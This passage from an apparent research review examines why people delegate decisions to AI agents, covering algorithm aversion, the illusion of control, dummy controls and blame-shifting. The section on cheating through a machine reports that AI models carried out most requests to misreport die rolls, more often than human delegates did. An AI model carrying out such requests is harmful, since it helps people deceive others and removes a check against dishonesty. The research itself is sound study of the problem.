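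None of these studies included a human forecaster whose work participants could adjust, so they don't show that the reluctance was about machines. A later experiment suggests that people may be reluctant to give up control even when no machine is involved. In *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* (Estache, Foucart and Georgalos, 2025), participants solved tasks and chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer, a partner's answer or a random draw between the two. They preferred their own answer to their partner's, as in earlier experiments, but did not prefer it to the draw.

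Partial control therefore made people less reluctant to delegate even when the delegate was human. But the draw also halved the chance that the partner's answer would count, so participants had less to object to. Some may also have liked leaving the matter to chance, which Freundt and colleagues couldn't rule out in their own experiment.

### How attitudes to machines vary

The 2015 studies showed that people can turn against an algorithm for the wrong reasons, but not how common this is. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, now give a better idea. Both report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. In both, d is positive when people respond better to AI and negative when they respond worse.

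Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, the average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI. Where either was missing, it was 0.50 against AI. If one person rates an AI, another rates a human, and ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means the AI gets the higher rating about 58% of the time. An effect of 0.50 against AI means the human does so about 64% of the time.

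Forecasting product sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films do not, because people want personal treatment even where AI does at least as well as humans. People can also see the same task differently. A recruiter may regard ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does better, while the applicants consider their applications very personal.

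The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades of research on consumers and found a slightly negative average effect (d = −0.21). By the same conversion, a human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Responses were worse in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. They were also worse when researchers called the technology a robot than when they called it an AI assistant or simply an algorithm.

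That last result is hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' finding that appreciation is stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. The two teams combined different sets of studies and sorted them differently, so relying on either result about robots would be unwise.

Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses have become less negative over time, with aversion close to zero in the most recent years, and that effects are smaller in more realistic experiments. People today may therefore react differently to a capable AI agent than students once did to a statistical model of business-school success. However, Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which is a reason for caution about concluding that people now readily accept AI.

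These averages describe how people feel about machines, not how willing they are to give up a decision. A traveller could think an AI agent is better than any human travel agent and still want to book the flight herself.

### Offering the same people both delegates

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) is the most direct test of the two explanations. It reports two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and the other about forecasting, in which participants' decisions affected their pay. In both, participants could keep the decisions or delegate them, and the researchers measured how willing each person was to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human.

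Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that these delegates performed better than they did. This fits a dislike of letting go. If people mainly distrusted machines, they should have delegated freely to the human and held back only from the AI, but participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. This matches the example of the woman who wants £6 from a human but only £5.60 from an algorithm. She sometimes refuses both kinds of delegate when they would earn her more, but she refuses the algorithm less often.

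Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. Their design supports this better than earlier designs did because the same participants responded to both the AI and the human delegate. This doesn't seem to have favoured the AI, since Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI is weaker when the same people respond to both an AI and a human than when separate groups do. The result also held for hiring, a social decision in which people might be expected to want a human's judgment, though participants acted as recruiters, not applicants.

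In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) removed the option to decide for oneself. Young adults acting as investors had to invest through either a human fund manager or an algorithm, and their pay depended on the one they chose. They cared about returns, had no strong preference between the two, and showed no sign of aversion to the algorithm.

In three earlier experiments reported in *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022), people also preferred delegating to AI over delegating to humans, especially when they stood to lose something. Showing how the delegate reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to humans but not to AI.

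Candrian and Scherer link their work to research on social risk, the risk people take when a result depends on another person. On this view, what needs explaining is how people react to the human delegate. He might be careless or have interests of his own, and people worry about this more when they could lose something. Showing them how he decides could relieve the worry, whereas they may not have had the same suspicions about the AI. This explanation would also fit the shape-guessing experiment, in which the prospect of a loss made little difference to how often people used an algorithm.

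The preference for AI can even extend to moral choices. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a choice between a donation that would help one child and one that would help seven. Some could delegate the choice to another participant and others to an AI, and those with the AI option delegated more often. This is surprising because people generally object, as observers, to machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that the decision-makers wanted to pass on responsibility, and could justify this to themselves more easily when they could claim that the AI was good at moral choices.

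### When people let go easily

In some settings most people delegate without much hesitation, which counts against a general dislike of letting go. Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a colleague offered people an algorithm that would choose between lotteries for them. According to a summary by TWI, a Swiss economics institute, most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected payoff.

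A second algorithm used people's previous choices to predict what they would choose, while avoiding obviously bad options. Clearly fewer people delegated to it than to the simple algorithm. This is odd if people keep decisions to get what they personally want, because the second algorithm was supposed to give them that. People were also more likely to abandon it after a lottery paid nothing, while a zero payoff didn't drive them away from the simple one. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference.

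One possible explanation is that people can easily check the simple rule and agree to it in advance. Someone who tells a machine to maximise her expected payoff has arguably already made the important decision and left only the arithmetic. An algorithm that predicts her taste takes over a judgment about her, and she can't easily tell whether it is right. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but it shows that an algorithm's stated goal can matter a great deal. The explanation also fits Freundt and colleagues' finding that the typical person would pay almost nothing to choose between two lotteries she liked equally.

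### Other reasons for refusing both delegates

Given Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's result, distrust of machines is unlikely to be the main reason for under-delegation in their two tasks. The remaining under-delegation may not all come from a preference for control, because people who overrate their own ability will refuse to delegate to a human or an AI. Telling them that the delegates perform better should reduce this error, but they may accept the figures as true of most people and consider themselves exceptions.

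Feelings about the human delegate can also affect comparisons with AI. A participant may feel that handing a decision to another person means admitting that he is better at it, and may find losing to a computer less embarrassing. She could then be more willing to use the AI because she doesn't want to defer to a peer, even if she has no particular liking for machines. If the human delegate were a doctor or a trusted friend, she might prefer the human.

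Some evidence suggests that people give human experts a larger role than AI in personal matters. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* describes a study of health and finance advice by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov. People wanted an AI to set out the options and leave the choice to them, but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. The study looked at advice rather than delegation, but it is a reason not to conclude from the hiring and forecasting experiments that people always let a machine go further than a human.

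Distrust of AI can also matter a good deal, even if people distrust humans more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, while those who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. These are stated preferences, and a correlation doesn't prove that trust causes people to delegate. But someone can have both concerns, as when a traveller who enjoys planning also doubts that the agent will choose a good hotel.

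Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf recommend that anyone trying to get people to use algorithms should address concerns about control as well as build trust. The evidence on remedies is compatible with this but doesn't point to control in particular. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. However, the changes these researchers consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which gives people more control.

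A participant may also believe that a delegate is more accurate on average and still feel that the result will be better if she has a hand in it. An experimenter can correct her estimate of her own accuracy by showing her the record, but that alone may not persuade her that her involvement makes no difference.

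## The illusion of control

Someone under an illusion of control overestimates how much their involvement affects the result, like a traveller who feels that checking a fare lowers it. This differs from overconfidence in one's skill. A traveller who overestimates how well she picks hotels is overconfident, but her choice still decides where she sleeps.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide overconfidence into overestimating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. People usually overestimate their performance most on the same tasks where they most underrate themselves compared with others. Someone can therefore overrate her own skill and still be willing to delegate, because she overrates other people's skill even more.

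One way to distinguish the illusion of control from an intrinsic value of choice is to ask what a person would do if she knew how much influence she really had. Someone who pays to pick her own lottery numbers because she expects them to win should stop paying once she accepts that every number has the same chance, whereas someone who simply likes picking numbers has no reason to stop. This test requires the person to accept the truth, and telling her is not always enough to convince her.

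### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion in 1975, defining it as a higher expectation of personal success than the objective odds justify. In her best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven buyers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one that a chooser had picked. The winner would get the $53 collected, so every ticket was worth $1 on average.

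Before the draw, Langer asked the workers how much they would want for their tickets. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who had chosen their tickets wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell. If only their beliefs about winning had determined these prices, the choosers would have been acting as if they had a 16% chance and the others a 4% chance, when the true chance was just under 2%.

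Langer proposed that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features they associate with skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and active involvement. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes another of Langer's experiments, in which 36 men bet up to 25 cents a round on drawing a higher card than their opponent. They bet more against a shy man with a nervous twitch and a jacket that was too small than against a confident, well-dressed one.

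Presson objects that Langer compared groups with each other and never tested their expectations against the true odds. In a study with Jane Roth, for example, Langer rigged a coin-guessing game so that everyone guessed 15 of 30 tosses correctly. People who had most of their successes early expected to get 54 of the next 100 right, compared with 51 and 49 in the other two groups. Langer and Roth did not report whether 54 was reliably different from 50. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people who had succeeded early did not expect to do significantly better than chance, but people who had failed early expected to do significantly worse.

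Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, give two other explanations for the ticket prices. Choosers may have picked a player they liked, or they may have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves. Either would raise the price even if choosers didn't believe their ticket was luckier.

### How reliable the effect is

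Stefan and David's meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. By the conversion used earlier for attitudes to AI, a person in a condition meant to produce the illusion would score higher than one in a comparison condition about 67% of the time. The effect is fairly large, but the experiments measured such different things that Stefan and David doubted whether they all concerned the same phenomenon.

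An earlier meta-analysis by Presson and Victor Benassi, published in 1996, found smaller effects when experimenters asked people directly how much control they had than when they inferred it from something else, such as a bet. Langer had expected reminders of chance to weaken the illusion, and a direct question may be such a reminder. But many people may never have believed they had control, and the indirect measures may have picked up liking, regret or excitement instead.

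Kühberger and colleagues tried to repeat the ticket experiment four times in 1995 and failed each time, according to the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, some participants picked a number, a colour or a chocolate, while others got one at random. Those who picked did not feel more likely to win, did not bet more, and did not expect to enjoy the chocolate more.

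The measures did show an effect when choosing gave people real control. In one experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on one of six numbers. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had picked their number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing could improve their odds, people who picked their number bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20.

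Choosers did seem more optimistic in four experiments that asked for exact probabilities. In one, where one of three identical-looking boxes contained $1, they gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who got a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues traced the gap to beliefs people already held. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will take it if she can choose, and then rate her own box highly. If she gets a box at random, it will probably be a different one. In two further experiments, about three in ten people gave the boxes unequal chances before they had one, even though the researchers had told them the chances were equal. Choosing a box did not strengthen these beliefs.

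Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. The share who gave unequal chances was 20.7% before anyone had a box, 22.2% among those who got one at random and 22.0% among those who chose one. Such beliefs were more common among people who had more symptoms of problem gambling and among those who were more superstitious.

Choice alone therefore probably doesn't create the illusion, at least in simple lotteries. A minority of people believe that some options are luckier, and choosing lets them act on this belief. The experiments don't show whether competition, familiarity or long involvement can create it. That question matters for someone who has been planning a trip for weeks.

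### What people pay for a useless choice

Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, tested whether the illusion makes people hold on to decisions. Their 138 participants spent five minutes adding numbers and another five counting letters. Nearly all preferred adding. A choice between "Task A" and "Task B" would then determine which task they repeated, but nobody knew which label stood for which task. Participants had to show they understood this by answering questions correctly.

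Participants stated the most they would pay, up to 50 cents, to make this blind choice themselves instead of leaving it to another participant. They also estimated their chance of getting the task they preferred in each case. About 26% thought they were more likely to get it if they chose blindly themselves, and 8% thought they were more likely to get it if the other person did.

Participants under the illusion bid 26.4 cents on average, and the rest bid 16.1 cents. The 53% who correctly put both chances at 50% still bid 15.1 cents on average, although more than half of them bid nothing. Those who did bid knew that choosing could not help them but were willing to pay for it anyway, as one would expect if they valued choosing for its own sake.

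If people under the illusion had bid like everyone else, the average bid would have fallen only from 18.8 to 16.1 cents. Sloof and von Siemens attribute more to the illusion, at least 44% of what people would pay, but they acknowledge that some other trait could explain both the beliefs and the bids. The experiment also shows that telling people the truth doesn't always dispel the illusion, since a quarter of the participants had just confirmed that the choice was blind and still believed they would make it better than a stranger.

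### Misjudging control in both directions

In experiments on pure chance, people have no control, so any error they make in estimating their control is an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, proposed that people estimate their control imperfectly. Suppose three people have no control and guess that they have 0%, 10% and 20%. Their average guess is 10%, which looks like an illusion of control. If they had complete control and made errors of the same size, they would guess 100%, 90% and 80%, and their average guess of 90% would be an underestimate.

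*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a version of the task in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of the screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People with little control overestimated it. Across three studies, Gino and colleagues found that people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

These data should be read with some caution. According to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, Harvard University asked in 2023 for the retraction of four other articles co-authored by Francesca Gino, because of concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors give information about the data in their joint papers, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He adds that a direct replication of the second study largely reproduced its result.

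Imperfect estimates can't explain Langer's ticket prices, because neither group had any control and only the people who chose their tickets asked for a lot more money. But they may explain why illusions of control seem so common in other experiments, without assuming that people want control.

Someone who supervises a capable machine often has a lot of influence over some parts of the result and little over others. A traveller using an AI agent can change a lot by setting the budget, refusing a payment or mentioning that her sister lives on the other side of the city, but she changes almost nothing by asking it to search again or choosing between two nearly identical fares. If the pattern from the mouse clicks carries over, she will overestimate her influence where it is small and underestimate it where it is large. She would then keep decisions she could safely delegate and give too little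 thought to her instructions and her veto.

### Felt, nominal and effective control

A driver who supervises an automated car has nominal control as long as she can take the wheel or brake whenever she wants. She has effective control only if she can notice a hazard and act in time to get a better result. Her felt control is her sense that she is directing the car. After the car has driven faultlessly for an hour, she may be looking at the scenery with one hand on the wheel. She still has full nominal control and perhaps much of her felt control, but very little effective control.

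The gap between perceived and actual control can be dangerous. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases that suggest operators may be unable to understand the situation and retake control when automation fails.

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues studied how this feeling changes as a machine takes over more of a task. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the simulator detected the conflict. Avoiding the other aircraft took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and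 pressing a button to carry it out. In one condition, the participants did all three steps. In the others, the computer did the first step, the first two, or all three.

After each set of nine trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with each additional step the computer took over. Participants also estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the result. People usually perceive such an interval as shorter when they have deliberately caused the result, and the estimates grew longer as automation increased. The two measures moved closely together, which makes it less likely that participants were just giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. However, the sample was very small, and the fully automated condition had no button press, so participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead.

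The condition in which participants only pressed the button resembles approving a purchase that an AI agent has prepared. The aircraft didn't turn until participants pressed the button, yet they felt less responsible for the turn than when they had also entered the heading. People who keep only the final step may therefore feel less in control than they expect.

Ueda and colleagues found that automation can also increase felt control. Sixty people across two experiments used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving target. Unknown to them, the computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. People felt more in control when it removed a third of each error than when they had no help. Felt control began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of each error. At 90%, a participant who was 50 pixels off saw an error of 5 pixels. When the joystick had no effect at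 all, people felt less in control than they did without help, although they thought they were performing better than ever.

One likely reason the results differ is that the pilots could see which steps the computer had taken over, while the joystick users kept moving their hands and saw roughly what they intended. People seem to judge their control partly by whether things turn out as they wanted. The joystick users felt more in control because the computer was helping move the cursor to the centre, where they wanted it. But a user who suddenly wanted it somewhere else could hardly have moved it there.

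### Controls that do nothing

A designer could exploit this by giving people a false feeling of control. For example, an AI agent for booking travel could have a slider marked "comfort" that does nothing. Users would move it, feel involved and let the agent book.

The slider might help people get better results. Being able to make even tiny changes to a forecast persuaded many people to use a more accurate model, and a dummy control might do the same without any loss of accuracy. Feeling in control may also be good for people. Presson cites research linking it to better physical health, closer adherence to medical treatment and easier adjustment to change, and the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that even exaggerated feelings of control promote mental health. Their critics reject this as a general claim, though some accept that such illusions can help people avoid painful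 truths about themselves.

People can feel in control when they are not. The Daily Omnivore's *Illusion of Control* (2014) describes a study of students receiving treatment for a fear of heights in a virtual lift. Those who wrongly believed they controlled the lift felt as much in control as those who did control it. If that feeling helps a frightened person stay in the lift, the illusion seems to harm no one.

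The objection to dummy controls is that people rely on them. A user who believes she can stop a purchase may not bother to set a spending limit on her card, so a dummy stop button could cost her a good deal of money. Even the harmless-looking slider misleads her about how much of the decision she is handing over. She agreed to share it but has given all of it away. The deception is worse if other people then hold her responsible for the result. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* recommends that designers take particular care in such cases over the balance between computer assistance and the sense of agency.

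A dummy control also fails to give people what they want if they value making the decision. Sloof and von Siemens's participants paid for a blind choice, but that choice determined which task they got, whereas moving a dummy slider changes nothing. A user who would be annoyed to learn this wanted control but got only the feeling of it. If she wouldn't mind and would keep using the slider, she has lost nothing, but the designer didn't need to deceive her.

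People can also get the benefits without being deceived. The small changes that people made to forecasts were real, and Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which a computer's help increased participants' sense of control even though they knew about the help. A designer can therefore give the slider a small but real effect. A harder case is a control that works but has far less effect than users think. A label saying that the slider changes the price by at most £2 would let them decide whether it is worth moving.

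## Who is held responsible for a delegated decision

Someone who lets an AI agent act for her may still have to explain the result to other people. Suppose an agent picked the hotel next to a building site in the earlier example of the four friends. The bad weekend had several causes, including the agent's choice, her decision to use the agent and the hotel's failure to mention the building work. Causing an outcome is different from being blamed for it, and her friends may blame her even though she played only a small part. She may also be answerable for the booking, meaning that she has to explain what went wrong and put it right. A person can be answerable without being to blame, like a dog owner who pays for a neighbour's ruined flower bed after somebody else left the gate open.

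A woman booking a hotel for her friends has a reason to choose it herself if she wants their thanks for a lovely one, and a reason to delegate if she hopes they will blame the AI agent for a bad one. If she expects them to blame her either way, delegating may still bring her less blame, because the agent may make fewer mistakes. Say, with invented figures, that she picks a bad hotel 8 times in 100 and the agent does so 5 times in 100. If her friends blame her equally for both, she will be blamed less often by delegating. To prefer choosing on these grounds, she must find blame for the agent's mistake more than 1.6 times as bad as blame for her own, since 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. She might feel that way if her friends would be angrier that she left the choice to a machine, or if she hates being blamed for something she didn't choose.

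### Passing the blame to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. They put Zurich students in groups of four and gave one student, the decider, 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs. She could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and a second student and 1 each to the other two. She could also delegate the choice to the second student, who would earn the same as she did from either division. One of the other two students, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

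When the decider chose the unequal split herself, she lost 4.27 points on average and the second student lost 0.75. When she delegated and he chose it, she lost only 1.31 points and he lost 3.96. This made delegating the best-paid option. Delegates chose the unequal split 40% of the time, so a decider's average earnings after punishment were:

choosing the unequal split: 9 − 4.27 = 4.73

choosing the equal split: 5 − 0.19 = 4.81

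delegating: 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93

If the others had punished her as heavily for her delegate's choice as for her own, delegating would have earned her only about 4.8 points, no more than choosing the equal split.

Deciders seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when the others could. Each of these one-round versions had only about 35 deciders, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

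Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people divide responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In this experiment, the chance of an unequal split was about 39% before anyone acted. Delegating raised it to 40%, and a delegate who then chose the unequal split raised it to 100%. If the other students had guessed these figures correctly, they should have put less than 2% of the blame on the decider. But she received about a quarter of the total punishment given to her and the delegate, perhaps because she could have guaranteed an equal split and didn't. This measure of responsibility still predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the result was or how unkind people's intentions seemed.

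People will even blame a delegate who has no power to produce a fair result. In an experiment in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the delegate could choose only between two unfair outcomes. When the decider delegated the choice, people punished the delegate more and the decider less than when the decider picked one of those outcomes directly. They did not punish the delegate more when all he could do was start a random draw between the two. People seem to shift blame to a delegate only if he at least appears to choose.

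Delegating to a machine may shift less blame than delegating to a person. Bartling and Fischbacher let some deciders delegate to a computerised die, which picked the unequal split 40% of the time. A decider lost 2.98 points to punishment when the die picked that split, compared with 4.64 when she chose it herself. Using the die spared her about a third of the punishment, while using a person spared her more than two-thirds. An AI agent probably falls somewhere in between, because it makes choices in a way that a die does not, but nobody can fine it.

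### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which nobody could punish the participants. Each of 597 people privately saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to report them.

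| Who reported the rolls, and how people instructed the machine | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The machine, after the participant wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| The machine, after the participant picked one of three sets of examples to train it | about 50% |
| The machine, after the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

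The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest, because she never has to spell out a lie such as reporting a six whenever the die shows a one. The dial also had five positions between the two extremes, which may have tempted people to compromise. But people cheated more through the machine even when they had to write out every rule, so the temptation to compromise can't be the whole explanation.

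About half of the participants delegated, whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions were vague, as would be expected if people were looking for a way to cheat with a clear conscience. In two later experiments, after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of people said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The chance to be vague therefore affected what people asked the machine to do much more than their willingness to use one. However, only a few cents were at stake, so people had little to gain from delegating.

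In the later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI delegates. In about a quarter of the instructions for the die task, they asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from the AI than from the human. In a tax-reporting task, they intended the AI to declare 82.9% of the income and the human 85.0%, a small but reliable difference.

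Human delegates carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for outright cheating, although they had a financial incentive to obey, while the AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, and they complied less when they were explicitly forbidden to misreport. The contrast still matters for responsibility, because a human delegate who refuses to lie protects the person who asked, and one who agrees shares the blame. If a machine obeys, the person who gave the request has nobody else to stop the lie or share the blame.

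Delegating does not always make people more selfish. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes the first results of a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, in which people controlled how an AI would act for them in four economic games. They were more generous through the AI when dividing money with someone who had no say. In the three games where the result depended on both players, they cooperated less through the AI than when they made the choices themselves. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, so profit, as well as conscience, seems to have mattered to them.

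### Giving a moral choice to an AI

In the donation experiments of Hüholt and Szech, most participants kept the decision whether the delegate was an AI or another participant. The choice was between a charity that would help one child and another that would help seven, and participants had no money of their own at stake. Of 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In larger German and American samples, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%.

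Hüholt and Szech tested whether people were delegating to escape responsibility by making the choice hypothetical for some of them. People delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%). They delegated to a human less often when it was real (15.9% compared with 20.7%), which the researchers had not expected. People who delegated also felt less responsible, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale and by a further 0.24 points if the delegate was an AI.

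People who could delegate a real decision to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.63 among people given a hypothetical decision. When the delegate was a human, the average rating of AI was 2.47 for both real and hypothetical decisions. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves to trust an AI when they want to give it a hard choice.

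The evidence for this is suggestive, but the change in ratings is small. Feeling less responsible could also make people more willing to delegate, rather than the reverse. When the students explained their choices, 44% of those who used the AI wrote that it would decide better, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Of the 27 or so who used a human, 44% mentioned responsibility and only one expected a better decision. By their own account, people chose the AI mainly for its judgment, but if Hüholt and Szech are right, people who had talked themselves into using it would say the same. Participants also knew that if they delegated, they would never learn which charity received the money, and some may have preferred not to know.

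Other people may not accept delegation as an excuse. Hüholt and Szech's review of earlier work includes a study by Feier and colleagues, in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated to a machine instead of a human. In another, by Gogoll and Uhl, observers gave smaller rewards to people who delegated to a machine. Dong and Bocian found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own misdeeds than for other people's. A user may therefore expect to escape more blame than she will. She may also lose credit, since delegating reduces the rewards that people receive for generous decisions, so the prospect of a good result can be a reason to make the decision herself.

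### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology rather than the person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched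 off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage focused much less on the control room's designers and on the managers, who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When one of them was driving correctly until the other wrongly intervened, people mostly blamed whichever had intervened, human or machine. In other crashes both made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. People then rated the human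 about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility, on a 100-point scale. This result came from two studies with 1,168 people in all. In three further studies the difference was between 3 and 11 points, so its usual size is uncertain.

People seem to have blamed the machine less because a human was there to share the blame. When a fully automated car hit a pedestrian, the car or its maker received a blame score of 75.6. The score fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to monitor the machine, and to 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was the backup.

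In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, regardless of how difficult the situation was.

People might blame a driver because they don't realise how hard it is to take over from a machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving 250 people stories about a car that drove well for a long time, then suddenly prompted the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or day-dreaming about a holiday.

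Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less for it or shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver's responsibility was about 65 points above the car's and 56 points above the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or her mind had wandered. A driver who reads the news at the wheel arguably deserves blame for making herself less able to avoid a crash. This is harder to say of a driver whose attention drifts after a long stretch with nothing to do, and her case is much closer to what Elish describes.

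The driver, the car and the manufacturer correspond roughly to the user, the AI agent and its developer. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments in which people dealt with either a human partner or an artificial one that performed equally well. People attributed less responsibility to the artificial partner, with a medium effect size. But these interactions involved only two parties, so the result doesn't show whether people assign the remaining responsibility to the user or the developer.

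If people judge purchases as they judge car crashes, they may blame a user for approving a bad purchase that an agent prepared, because she had nominal control, even if she had little chance of noticing the problem. A user who mainly wants to avoid blame might do better to make the decision herself or leave it entirely to the agent. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because her friends could still blame her for using an agent at all.

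Blaming people who could not have done otherwise is unfair. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the state should condemn a driver for inattention under criminal law only if it could really have expected her to foresee and prevent the danger. A user with only nominal control over an AI agent can similarly object to being blamed for its mistakes. The developer could give her effective control or accept responsibility for those mistakes itself. Either would remove the unfairness, but only effective control would satisfy a user who wants to make the decision herself.

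### Whether machines leave a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An operator who follows the manual can predict what an ordinary machine will do and is responsible for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so the operator and the manufacturer may both be unable to predict what it will do.

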